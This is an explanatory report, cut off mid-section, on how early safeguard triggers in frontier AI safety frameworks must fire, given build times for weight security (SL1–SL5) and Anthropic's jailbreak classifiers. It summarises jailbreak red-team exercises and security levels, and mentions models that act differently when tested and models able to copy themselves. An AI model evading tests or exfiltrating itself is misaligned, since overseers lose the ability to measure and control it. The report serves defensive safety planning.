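# Safeguard implementation lead time and how early AI risk triggers must fire

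## What is a safeguard trigger, and why does building time matter?

Many of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI developers, have promised to protect their models more strongly as the models become more dangerous. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter on its use or protection of its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without restrictions. A safeguard trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to start or complete a safeguard. Most triggers concern what a model can do. For example, once tests suggest that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the developer must protect it more strongly. Some safeguards take months or years to build, so a trigger that fires only when developers can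 measure the danger may fire too late.

Developers publish these promises in documents with different names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework; the general term is "frontier AI safety framework". Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, identifies two main components. The developer first names the conditions under which continuing without further protection could be too dangerous. It then commits to add that protection when those conditions arise or, if the protection falls short, to stop scaling up and deploying its models.

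A developer could state those conditions in terms of training computation, as the European Union's AI Act does when it places stricter duties on providers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Computation is easy to count and can even be predicted before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Another option is to limit risk itself. US aviation rules hold that a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider this the more principled approach but judge estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework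 calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes it as the most common kind of threshold.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment ties a capability threshold to a safeguard. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the standard form: if a model has capability X, then "risk mitigations Y must be in place", and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire. It corresponds to the danger level in the following sections, which is the capability at which a given safeguard must already be working.

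Karnofsky's example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A developer may deploy a model with this ability only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Both conditions are needed because users can often talk a model out of its refusals (a "jailbreak"), and a thief with the weights can undo the refusal training even in a model that resists every jailbreak.

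Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can support such a commitment because it would bring safeguards soon, and people who expect them late or never can support it because it would require little beyond testing. But Karnofsky concedes that voluntary promises will not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and that the approach suits discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up from many small incidents. Pistillo reports complaints that companies have worded their thresholds so loosely that reasonable observers could disagree about whether a model has crossed one, as with OpenAI's original phrase "meaningfully improved assistance". Such disputes also take time, and they arise just when a developer has to decide whether to act.

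The idea dates from 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September that year. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company undertook to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A week later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, set out the general concept in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The paper describes the aim as keeping protective measures ahead of whatever dangerous capabilities AI systems have, and credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), whose final version appeared in *Science* in May 2024, called on major companies to lay out "if-then" commitments until regulation was complete. Karnofsky,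 who had worked with METR on the concept, explained it to a wider audience in two papers in 2024. In the first, he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Companies have been quick to adopt safety frameworks, at least on paper. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them, and four more joined later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and describes if-then commitments as a key part of these documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. All twelve include deployment safeguards and eleven cover the security of model weights, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give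 conditions for halting development. Three companies therefore promise safeguards without naming a capability that would call for them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no framework at all at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

Frameworks are also becoming a legal requirement. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and to describe how they define and assess their thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI bears directly on early warning because it requires signatories to define, for each major risk, at least one tier that their model has not yet reached. Thresholds set in advance may still change before any model meets them. METR's *Published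 company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them since February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* rates the effectiveness of the frameworks as uncertain, partly because outsiders have so far done little to check compliance.

### Capability evaluations

To apply an if-then commitment, a developer has to find out what its model can do. A capability evaluation tests a model's knowledge or skill in a particular field, in this case a dangerous one. Good testers try hard to draw out the model's best performance, since a different prompt, further training or extra tools may reveal an ability that a casual test misses.

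In principle, the most informative test of the weapons tripwire would be an experiment in which amateurs tried to make and release a real weapon with the model's help, while a control group tried without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. Volunteers might attempt laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, though this is expensive and takes a long time. When Karnofsky wrote, testers far more often used simple tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry, which are strictly easier than the dangerous task itself.

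A model that fails an easy test of questions about making a weapon is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but a model that passes might be close to the danger level or still some way off. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could, in principle, run within a year or so. One example tests whether the model can guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model does well on limit evals, he writes, the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability, because there is no practical way left to check.

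A poor result is not conclusive either. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues point out that evaluations can demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model may show it in a slightly different setting or after later improvements. They conclude that decisions that depend on a model staying below a red line need large safety margins. The problem has since grown, as the *International AI Safety Report* finds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. In 2025, several developers responded to this kind of uncertainty by applying stronger safeguards as a precaution, after early warning alerts or tests that could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

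A developer that waits for clear proof is thus likely to act after the danger has begun. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, a gap in capability between the trigger and the danger level, so that the developer acts when evaluations suggest that the tripwire is near. The buffer allows for measurement errors and can also give the developer time to build safeguards.

### Weights, internal use and public release

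Safeguards have different deadlines, even when the same capability calls for them. In METR's bioweapons example, security against theft has to be strong enough before the developer builds the model, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as training produces them. Filters, monitoring and refusal training have to work before anyone uses the model. RAND, a US research organisation, grades security against theft from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop the top operations of the strongest states.

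"Anyone" includes the company's own staff. METR holds that a developer that can't stop users from getting help with weapons should not deploy the model, either inside or outside the company. Internal use often begins well before public release, so controls on employees' access and on what the model may do within the company's systems are needed before the filters on a public product. For some capabilities, the main risk is internal. METR's second example is a model that can acquire resources and copy itself to other computers, so its weights need protection from outside thieves and potentially from the model itself.

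If a developer's public filters are late, it can hold back a release until they work, though it loses revenue. It can postpone internal use in the same way. But postponing a release does not protect weights that already sit on poorly secured servers. To avoid that exposure, the developer has to stop training before the model reaches the danger level.

### Lead time, response time and warning time

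Karnofsky's second paper explains which safeguards need an if-then commitment. If a quick, cheap measure would remove most of a risk, a developer can simply adopt it once the risk seems somewhat plausible. If-then commitments are meant for measures that are very costly or, more importantly, "take a lot of advance preparation". The Frontier Model Forum also expects that severe weapons and cyber risks may take "significant resources and lead-time" to address before deployment. Building time therefore matters most for the safeguards that these commitments cover. Yet the standard wording, "must be in place", sets a deadline for having a working safeguard but no date for starting to build it.

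Three quantities help to work out that starting date. *Implementation lead time* is the time from the decision to build a safeguard until it works and has passed its tests. *Response time* is longer: it consists of the wait for the next evaluation, the time to decide, and the implementation lead time. *Warning time* is the time between the firing of a trigger and a model's arrival at the danger level. The basic requirement is that

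warning time ≥ wait for the next evaluation + time to decide + implementation lead time.

The sum includes the wait for the next evaluation because a trigger, as the term is used here, fires when a model meets the condition, even if no one has yet run the test that would reveal it.

Consider an invented developer that needs better security for its weights:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The model in training reaches the trigger level, and the trigger fires |
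| 1 April | The next scheduled evaluation reveals this |
| 1 May | Management decides to build the safeguard |
| 1 July | The model reaches the danger level |
| 1 November | The safeguard works and has passed its tests |

The warning time is four months and the response time is eight. From July to the end of October, the developer has a dangerous model without the protection it promised, although nobody missed a test or broke a rule. Even with continuous testing and an immediate decision, the safeguard would not be ready until 1 September, two months late, because construction alone takes six months. Under the original procedures, the trigger would have had to fire by 1 November of the previous year for the safeguard to be ready on time.

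The same trigger would have been early enough for a filter that takes two months to build, since one month of waiting, one of deciding and two of building add up to exactly four. Whether a trigger is early enough depends on the safeguard attached to it. If a framework attaches several safeguards to one threshold, the trigger must be early enough for the slowest one, or work on the slow ones must start separately.

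A developer can also begin building safeguards before any trigger fires. Karnofsky describes a company that expects tripwire capabilities in "N years" and staffs its teams so that the safeguards will be ready by then. This works if the company can estimate both when the capability will arrive and how long the safeguards will take to build, but for some safeguards the lead time is unknown. Karnofsky sees no guarantee that reliable resistance to jailbreaks will arrive on any particular schedule, and he thinks it is unclear when developers will be able to detect or control a model that seeks power against their wishes. METR wrote in 2023 that safeguards for the most extreme capabilities might require advances in basic science over a long and unpredictable period, and suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause in that case.

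If warning time is shorter than response time, a pause would have to make up the difference. But a pause has become less dependable. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. This makes it more important to start work on safeguards early enough.

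## How long do the safeguards take to build?

Of the major safeguards, protecting model weights probably takes the longest, and it has the most detailed public plans. Most of these plans use the SL1 to SL5 scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND lists the measures it considers the minimum for each level, but it intends the lists as a guide for security teams, not a certification standard.

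The table below shows the attackers that each level should stop and the resources they might put into one operation. The figures up to SL4 follow RAND's definitions, which also appear in AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for SL5.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation |
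|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at no one in particular | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 professionals |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Up to $10 million, a year, about 100 people |
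| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people |

Each level includes everything below it, and the work grows steeply. At SL2, a company mostly has to apply good industry practice thoroughly. It keeps the weights on a limited number of monitored servers, encrypts them and hires outsiders to test its defences. At SL3, it has to assume that an attacker already has a way in, perhaps as an employee, so it gives fewer people access to the weights and requires them to use a narrow software interface that makes copying hard.

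SL4 calls for specialised hardware at the critical points, because software and general-purpose machines are no longer trusted there. This may change how a company sets up its data centres. At SL5, all copies of the weights except those in production use stay on a network with no outside connection. RAND's lists require two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

### What RAND found in 2024

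RAND's team interviewed 32 experts (31 by the count in its conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were government security specialists, experts from the wider security industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The team compiled a list of 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from password guessing to a military takeover of the site. Experts rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. The team generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it counters. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably infeasible for attackers at SL1 to SL3 but feasible for states, so a company that has fully implemented SL3 may never have prepared for them.

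The ratings measure how feasible attacks are. RAND gives no comparable estimate of how long defences take to build, only general judgements. It wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It also warned that some of the work, such as redesigning data centres and tightly limiting access to weights, might take years. Although RAND had left out measures that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, many of the remaining ones did not yet exist as products, and running a model for customers at SL5 needed further research and development.

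The only specific number from this period is second-hand. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) cited RAND's shorter interim report as suggesting that some of the research for SL5 could take "as long as five years". Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, added that he didn't know enough to judge the estimate and hoped it was wrong.

RAND generally advises companies to finish one level properly before spending heavily on the next. But it says a company that has to move up several levels within a few years may need to start the slow measures for the higher levels while it is still working on the lower ones. Suppose, for illustration, that SL3 takes one year of work, SL4 one and a half, and SL5 three. The company would need five and a half years to do them one after another, but only three if it could start them all at once. In practice some measures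 depend on others, so the real figure would lie between the two.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3, but at SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about what would work at all. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The lead time for stopping states is the same as for SL3 if the first group is right, but no lead time is long enough if the second is. RAND's lists for the upper levels are a compromise between such views, and any schedule based on them carries the same uncertainty.

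Experts disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A company that disagrees internally about such a measure will also take longer to decide on it.

### SL3, SL4 and where developers stand

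Developers will probably need SL3 and SL4 before SL5, but published estimates of how long these levels take to build are hard to find. The closest thing to a measured duration comes from Anthropic, which promised in its first policy, in September 2023, to protect weights against non-state attackers once its models reached a level called ASL-3. It put that protection into effect twenty months later, in May 2025. ASL-3 is roughly comparable to SL3, though Anthropic promises less protection against sophisticated insiders. Twenty months is only an approximate building time, because outsiders do not know when the work began or how steadily it continued.

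Informal estimates of developers' progress suggest a similar pace. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. She thought a few might have begun on parts of SL4 and that some were far behind. If both were right, the typical company advanced by less than one level in fifteen months. But these are two people's impressions, and Thiergart noted that companies do not publish which level they have reached.

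A developer's stated security goal does not show how long the developer needs to reach it. For example, AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, described a Google DeepMind framework that recommended security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on the capability.

Companies also lack settled standards to build to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the draft standard for SL5 at a workshop in July 2026. It published its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), the same month. The law firm Wiley explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST's draft covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, supply chains and staff to a later initiative. Those three areas are among the slowest parts of high security to put in place.

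### The slow parts of SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, tries to identify what developers have to start early. Its participants include security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Thiergart, who leads the group, and her colleagues published a first draft standard in March 2026. It covers only measures that a company must plan years in advance, and leaves the many other controls that SL5 requires to later versions. The draft gives no duration for any single item, so it offers only expert judgement about which tasks are slow and why.

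The building comes first because everything else goes inside it. Thiergart and colleagues adopt much of ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form one unbroken enclosure that blocks sound and radio signals. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and every opening for power or cooling must preserve the barrier. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can follow a colleague in. Racks that process the most sensitive models need an additional 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping signal to one ten-billionth.

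A company would struggle to fit such an enclosure around a hall full of running machines. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, concludes that building security in is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) puts lead times for essential infrastructure at years. Companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and each ordinary hall they finish is another they would later have to rebuild or replace.

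AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, present a different problem because developers usually buy them from other companies. Weights must be unencrypted while a chip computes with them, which makes the chip a target. Under the draft, each accelerator must prove its identity with a key fixed in the hardware at the factory, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. It must also encrypt its links to other chips and keep the host computer out of its protected memory, even if an attacker controls that computer.

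Engineers have to design these features into the chip before tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues estimate that the features take years to develop, and they advise companies to approach chip makers while the architecture can still change. A company that discovers after tape-out that a feature is missing can't add it to chips it already owns and has to wait for a later generation.

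RAND's experts agreed in 2024 that confidential computing, which protects data even while a machine processes it, was the strategic next step and feasible in the near term. By March 2026, commercial products still fell short of SL5. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depended on a protected area in the host's processor, and the commercial designs did not try to stop physical attacks. Another weakness is that an attacker can combine permitted operations to leak data. A company might be able to address this without waiting for new chips by running only blocks of operations it has checked in advance, but this would complicate its software.

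Once the building is finished and has suitable chips, the company still needs trusted staff to work in it. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Only staff at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Candidates complete a long disclosure form modelled on the US security clearance form, and for the two highest levels the company also interviews them and their references. A company that started vetting only after the danger had arrived would therefore have a secure site that few of its engineers could use.

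Private companies can't see everything a government investigator can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the strongest states. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Official clearances are not an easy substitute. Thiergart considers the US process too slow for the AI industry, which also relies heavily on technical staff who are not US citizens. Some state laws may also restrict employee monitoring. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes building a strong security culture as a long task, and a harder one if the company did not prioritize security from the start.

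Checks on suppliers have to begin before the equipment arrives. The draft requires an inventory of suppliers, security terms that also bind their subcontractors, and inspections for tampering and counterfeits, including X-rays of critical parts. A backdoor that an attacker plants in a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection on that chip. A company that buys first and checks later might have to replace equipment its whole data centre depends on. Moving production to trusted countries would take even longer, and Thiergart thinks there is no time for it.

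The same part of the draft covers data entering the secure environment, since an attacker can hide harmful content in the data. Companies must quarantine outside data until it passes screening. But reliably detecting such content remains an open research problem. The draft describes the necessary breakthroughs as uncertain, so no one can sensibly estimate a lead time for this safeguard.

Making it possible to work on an isolated network takes longer than disconnecting it, which a company could do in an afternoon. The draft places the weights in enclaves inside a larger network that is cut off from the outside, and hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave. The time needed to steal the weights is at least their size divided by that limit. Copying two terabytes of weights, for example, would take about two days at 100 megabits per second and about six months at one megabit per second.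 The draft does not yet specify how low the limit should be.

A low limit also slows legitimate traffic. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks. Training one model across several sites may become impossible, or may need very different methods from today's. Inside an enclave, researchers could no longer write and run code interactively, because all code must pass tests and be signed before it runs. A company that wants to train under these conditions has to choose its site and adapt its research methods long before it cuts the connection.

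### Long preparation, short activation

The Task Force wants companies to have the option of working at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but does not ask them to do so now. Once a company decides to activate SL5, it should be able to do so within six months. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the organisation behind the project, puts activation at three to six months. The lead time therefore includes years of preparation followed by months of activation.

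The target allows just under two to just under four years for preparation, counting from March 2026. This is an ambition, not an estimate of how long the work will take. In May 2025, Thiergart spoke of creating the option within three years, but argued that the work needed to happen in one or two and was already about three years late. SL5 is mainly intended for a company close to fully automating its AI research, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. On that timetable, SL5 would arrive just in time at best. On its page, the Institute for Security and Technology is more pessimistic and considers it likely that automated AI research will come first without a change of course.

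Preparation makes a large difference to the response time. If a prepared developer waits one month for the next evaluation and takes another to decide, it needs eight months in all:

1 month (evaluation) + 1 month (decision) + 6 months (activation) = 8 months.

An unprepared developer also needs years for construction, chip design and vetting before it can activate safeguards. The trigger for activation can therefore be set much closer to the danger level than the trigger for preparation. When preparation has to start, a model may be so far from the danger level that tests show nothing alarming.

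No developer has yet shown that it can move its models and researchers into an SL5 environment in six months. Developers would also have to keep their preparations current. The draft calls for companies to rescreen staff every 13 to 18 months, and a company that buys a new generation of chips would have to check the new chips' security features. A developer that prepared in 2028 and then let the work lapse could not count on moving within six months in 2030.

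Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, thinks that if national security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the US would still be years away from being able to do so. His paper *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the US government lead much of the preparation over two to three years. He recommends a feasibility study, followed by small pilot sites that can run models but not train large ones. Only then would the government and industry build full-scale facilities, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. In an emergency, a developer that discovers after training that a model needs stronger protection could also move it to a pilot site, although the weights would have been exposed during training and until the move.

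Nevo argues that developing these tools does not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them until they become necessary. This argument is more convincing for research and pilot sites than for whole data centres, where a company must pay for shielding and special hardware years before it knows whether it will need them. Ladish guessed that SL5 might consume about a third of an AI company's budget. As Nevo points out, a company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that do not. If companies wait for each other or for the government, preparation may start late even when everyone knows how long it takes.

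The 2024 judgement that SL5 was impossible no longer holds for tightly restricted sites that run finished models. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), such facilities "can be implemented today using proven technologies". They would separate systems strictly, use one-way data links and rely on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. Because connections would be limited, the software fixed and physical access restricted, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. However, RAND's next steps are detailed design and prototypes, and a developer that wants to train a new model at SL5 still faces the chip and network problems described above.

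### Filters on use: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic took the better part of a year to bring its Constitutional Classifiers from a working prototype into service, even though filters of this kind need no new buildings or chips. The classifiers are separate AI models that check the conversation between a user and the main model, and they limit what users can ask and receive. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. The developers write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. A language model then generates many examples of both, including translations and typical jailbreak styles, and the classifiers learn from these. One classifier checks the user's input. Another checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through.

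In August 2024, Anthropic invited outside testers to attack a prototype safeguard. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation for everyday use.

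The revised version was practical enough to deploy. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 86 percent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. The classifiers raised the share of refused conversations on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. The 4.4 percent figure does not mean that the revision was weaker than the prototype, which was tested by people searching for a universal jailbreak rather than by automated attacks.

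Anthropic put a demonstration of the revised version online from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight levels of forbidden questions. Some 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind as part of activating ASL-3.

More than nine months passed between the invitation to attack the prototype and the deployment of its successor with a model that needed it. The full lead time was longer, because Anthropic had already designed and trained the prototype by August 2024. Much of the remaining work went into reducing wrongful refusals and computing costs. In an emergency, a developer could deploy a cruder filter sooner and accept that it would block many legitimate users. A filter's lead time therefore depends much more than a shielded building's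 on how much inconvenience and expense the developer will tolerate.

Later versions can also build on earlier work. When a new threat appears, developers can keep the method, rewrite the constitution and generate new training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a second generation, published in January 2026, about eight months after the first went into service. It judges each answer together with the question that led to it. A check that needs little computation screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go to a more demanding one. The design needs about one-fortieth of the computation of a simpler classifier that also examines whole exchanges. It refused 0.05 percent of real traffic and held up well in more than 1,700 hours of attacks by human testers.

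These dates come from one company with a large research team and the fairly narrow aim of blocking help with weapons capable of mass casualties. A developer that copies the published method could be faster, but filtering a field such as computer security could take longer because harmless and harmful requests look similar.

### Lead times compared

Only the first three rows of the table are based on actual dates. The others are goals or expert judgements, and two of them have no time estimate.

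| Safeguard | Lead time | What sets the pace | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, first generation | More than nine months from prototype to deployment | Wrongful refusals, computing cost, testing by attackers | Measured at one company; earlier work not counted |
| Classifiers, second generation | About eight months from first deployment to publication | Efficiency and newly found weaknesses | Measured at one company; start of work unknown |
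| Weight security close to SL3 | Twenty months from promise to activation | Limits on staff access, monitoring, insider threats | Measured at one company; start of work unknown |
| SL4 | No published estimate found | Specialised hardware, changes to data centres | None on timing; experts disagree about the measures |
| SL5, preparation | About two to four years from March 2026 | The slowest of the items below | The Task Force's target |
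| Secure buildings | Years | Site, construction, shielding | Expert judgement |
| Secure accelerators | Years | Chip design and the makers' plans | Expert judgement |
| Vetted staff and checked suppliers | Years | Investigations, law, access to government information, inspections | Expert judgement |
| Isolated networks suitable for training | Years | New training methods, limits on data transfer | Expert judgement; feasibility across several sites uncertain |
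| Detection of harmful content in outside data | Unknown | An unsolved research problem | None on timing |
| SL5, activation after preparation | Six months from the decision | Completeness and upkeep of the preparation | The Task Force's target, untested |

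## How far below the danger level must a trigger be set?

To place the trigger, a developer needs to know both how long the safeguard takes to build and how fast its models improve. The faster the models improve, the further below the danger level the trigger has to be.

Let R be the response time. Take a developer that tests its models every three months, needs one month to decide and takes eight months to build and test the safeguard. A model might reach the trigger the day after a test, so the developer has to count the full three months:

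R = 3 + 1 + 8 = 12 months.

Now suppose that capability, on some numerical scale, doubles every d months. In R months it doubles R/d times, which multiplies it by 2<sup>R/d</sup>. Call the danger level K. If a model must not reach K for another R months, its capability today can be at most K divided by that factor:

trigger ≤ K × 2<sup>−R/d</sup>.

With a response time of 12 months, the results are:

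| Doubling time (d) | Doublings in 12 months | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | K/4 |
| 4 months | 3 | K/8 |
| 3 months | 4 | K/16 |

Because the doubling time d is in the exponent, small changes in the pace of progress change the trigger a lot. Halving the doubling time from six months to three squares the divisor, from 4 to 16. A shorter response time R lets the developer set the trigger higher. With a doubling time of four months, testing monthly instead of quarterly would cut R to ten months, and the developer could raise the trigger from K/8 to about K/5.7.

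For the slowest safeguards, the formula gives trigger levels too low to be useful. A developer that has already prepared for SL5 might need eight months to respond, which puts the trigger at K/4 if capability doubles every four months. If preparation takes three years and the developer has not begun, R is 44 months and the trigger falls to K/2,048. Tests would not detect any capability at that level, so the developer would have to start preparing on a chosen date or in response to a forecast.

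### Taking the doubling time from METR's data

The best-known estimate of the pace of progress comes from METR, which measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR gives models tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. METR then fits a curve to each model's results to find its "time horizon", the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

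In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from an enlarged set of 228 tasks, with a different doubling time for each starting date. The table applies these doubling times to a response time of 12 months. For illustration, the last column assumes a danger level of 160-hour tasks, or about a month of full-time work.

| Trend measured | Doubling time | Highest safe trigger | If K is a 160-hour task |
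|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | K/3.6 | 44 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | K/6.9 | 23 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | K/17 | 9 hours |

The middle figure, a little over four months, is a reasonable default. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the trigger between about K/11 and K/5. The 89-day figure reflects recent progress better, but it is based on less data and METR gives no interval for it. A developer that considers late protection much worse than early spending should still use the 89-day figure.

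These figures seem to depend less on the method than on the choice of period. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The estimated horizons of individual models were less robust, which is a separate reason to leave a margin below the danger level.

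By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so nobody could have reliably checked whether a model had reached the 23-hour or 44-hour trigger in the 160-hour example. The 9-hour trigger was measurable, but the best models had probably already passed it. In November 2026, METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update's full title, shortened here to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

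### Why task length is only a stand-in

Nobody has established the task length at which a model becomes dangerous. Helping an amateur make a biological weapon takes knowledge of biology and laboratory technique, which METR's tasks do not cover. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A developer might therefore use METR's doubling time for another field, but it has to find the danger level by running tests in that field.

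METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work because they are self-contained and a computer can score the result. Performance dropped substantially when METR judged whole pieces of work instead of relying on automatic scores. The November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, on these tasks, models designed no evaluations that METR's staff found useful and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

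Progress may also be faster where answers are easy to check, because developers can use automatic checks in training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. So METR's trend is probably a better guide to hacking, which resembles the tasks METR uses, than to dangers that depend on judgement or physical skill.

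Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Early versions of GPT-4 had horizons of about three and a half minutes, so part of the rapid growth since 2023 may come from models moving through this easier range. If so, the doubling times since 2023 and 2024 somewhat overstate how fast models will pass through a buffer at longer task lengths.

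Many tests of dangerous capability have no scale on which K/8 is meaningful. A model that answers 10 percent of exam questions does not have an eighth of the ability of one that answers 80 percent. For these tests, the developer has to estimate the date when a model will reach the danger level, subtract the response time, and set the trigger at the score it expects models to have on the resulting date.

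### Converting a compute buffer into months

A developer can also express the buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a company trains with three times as much computation, and its algorithms need only a third as much as before for the same result, its effective compute has increased ninefold.

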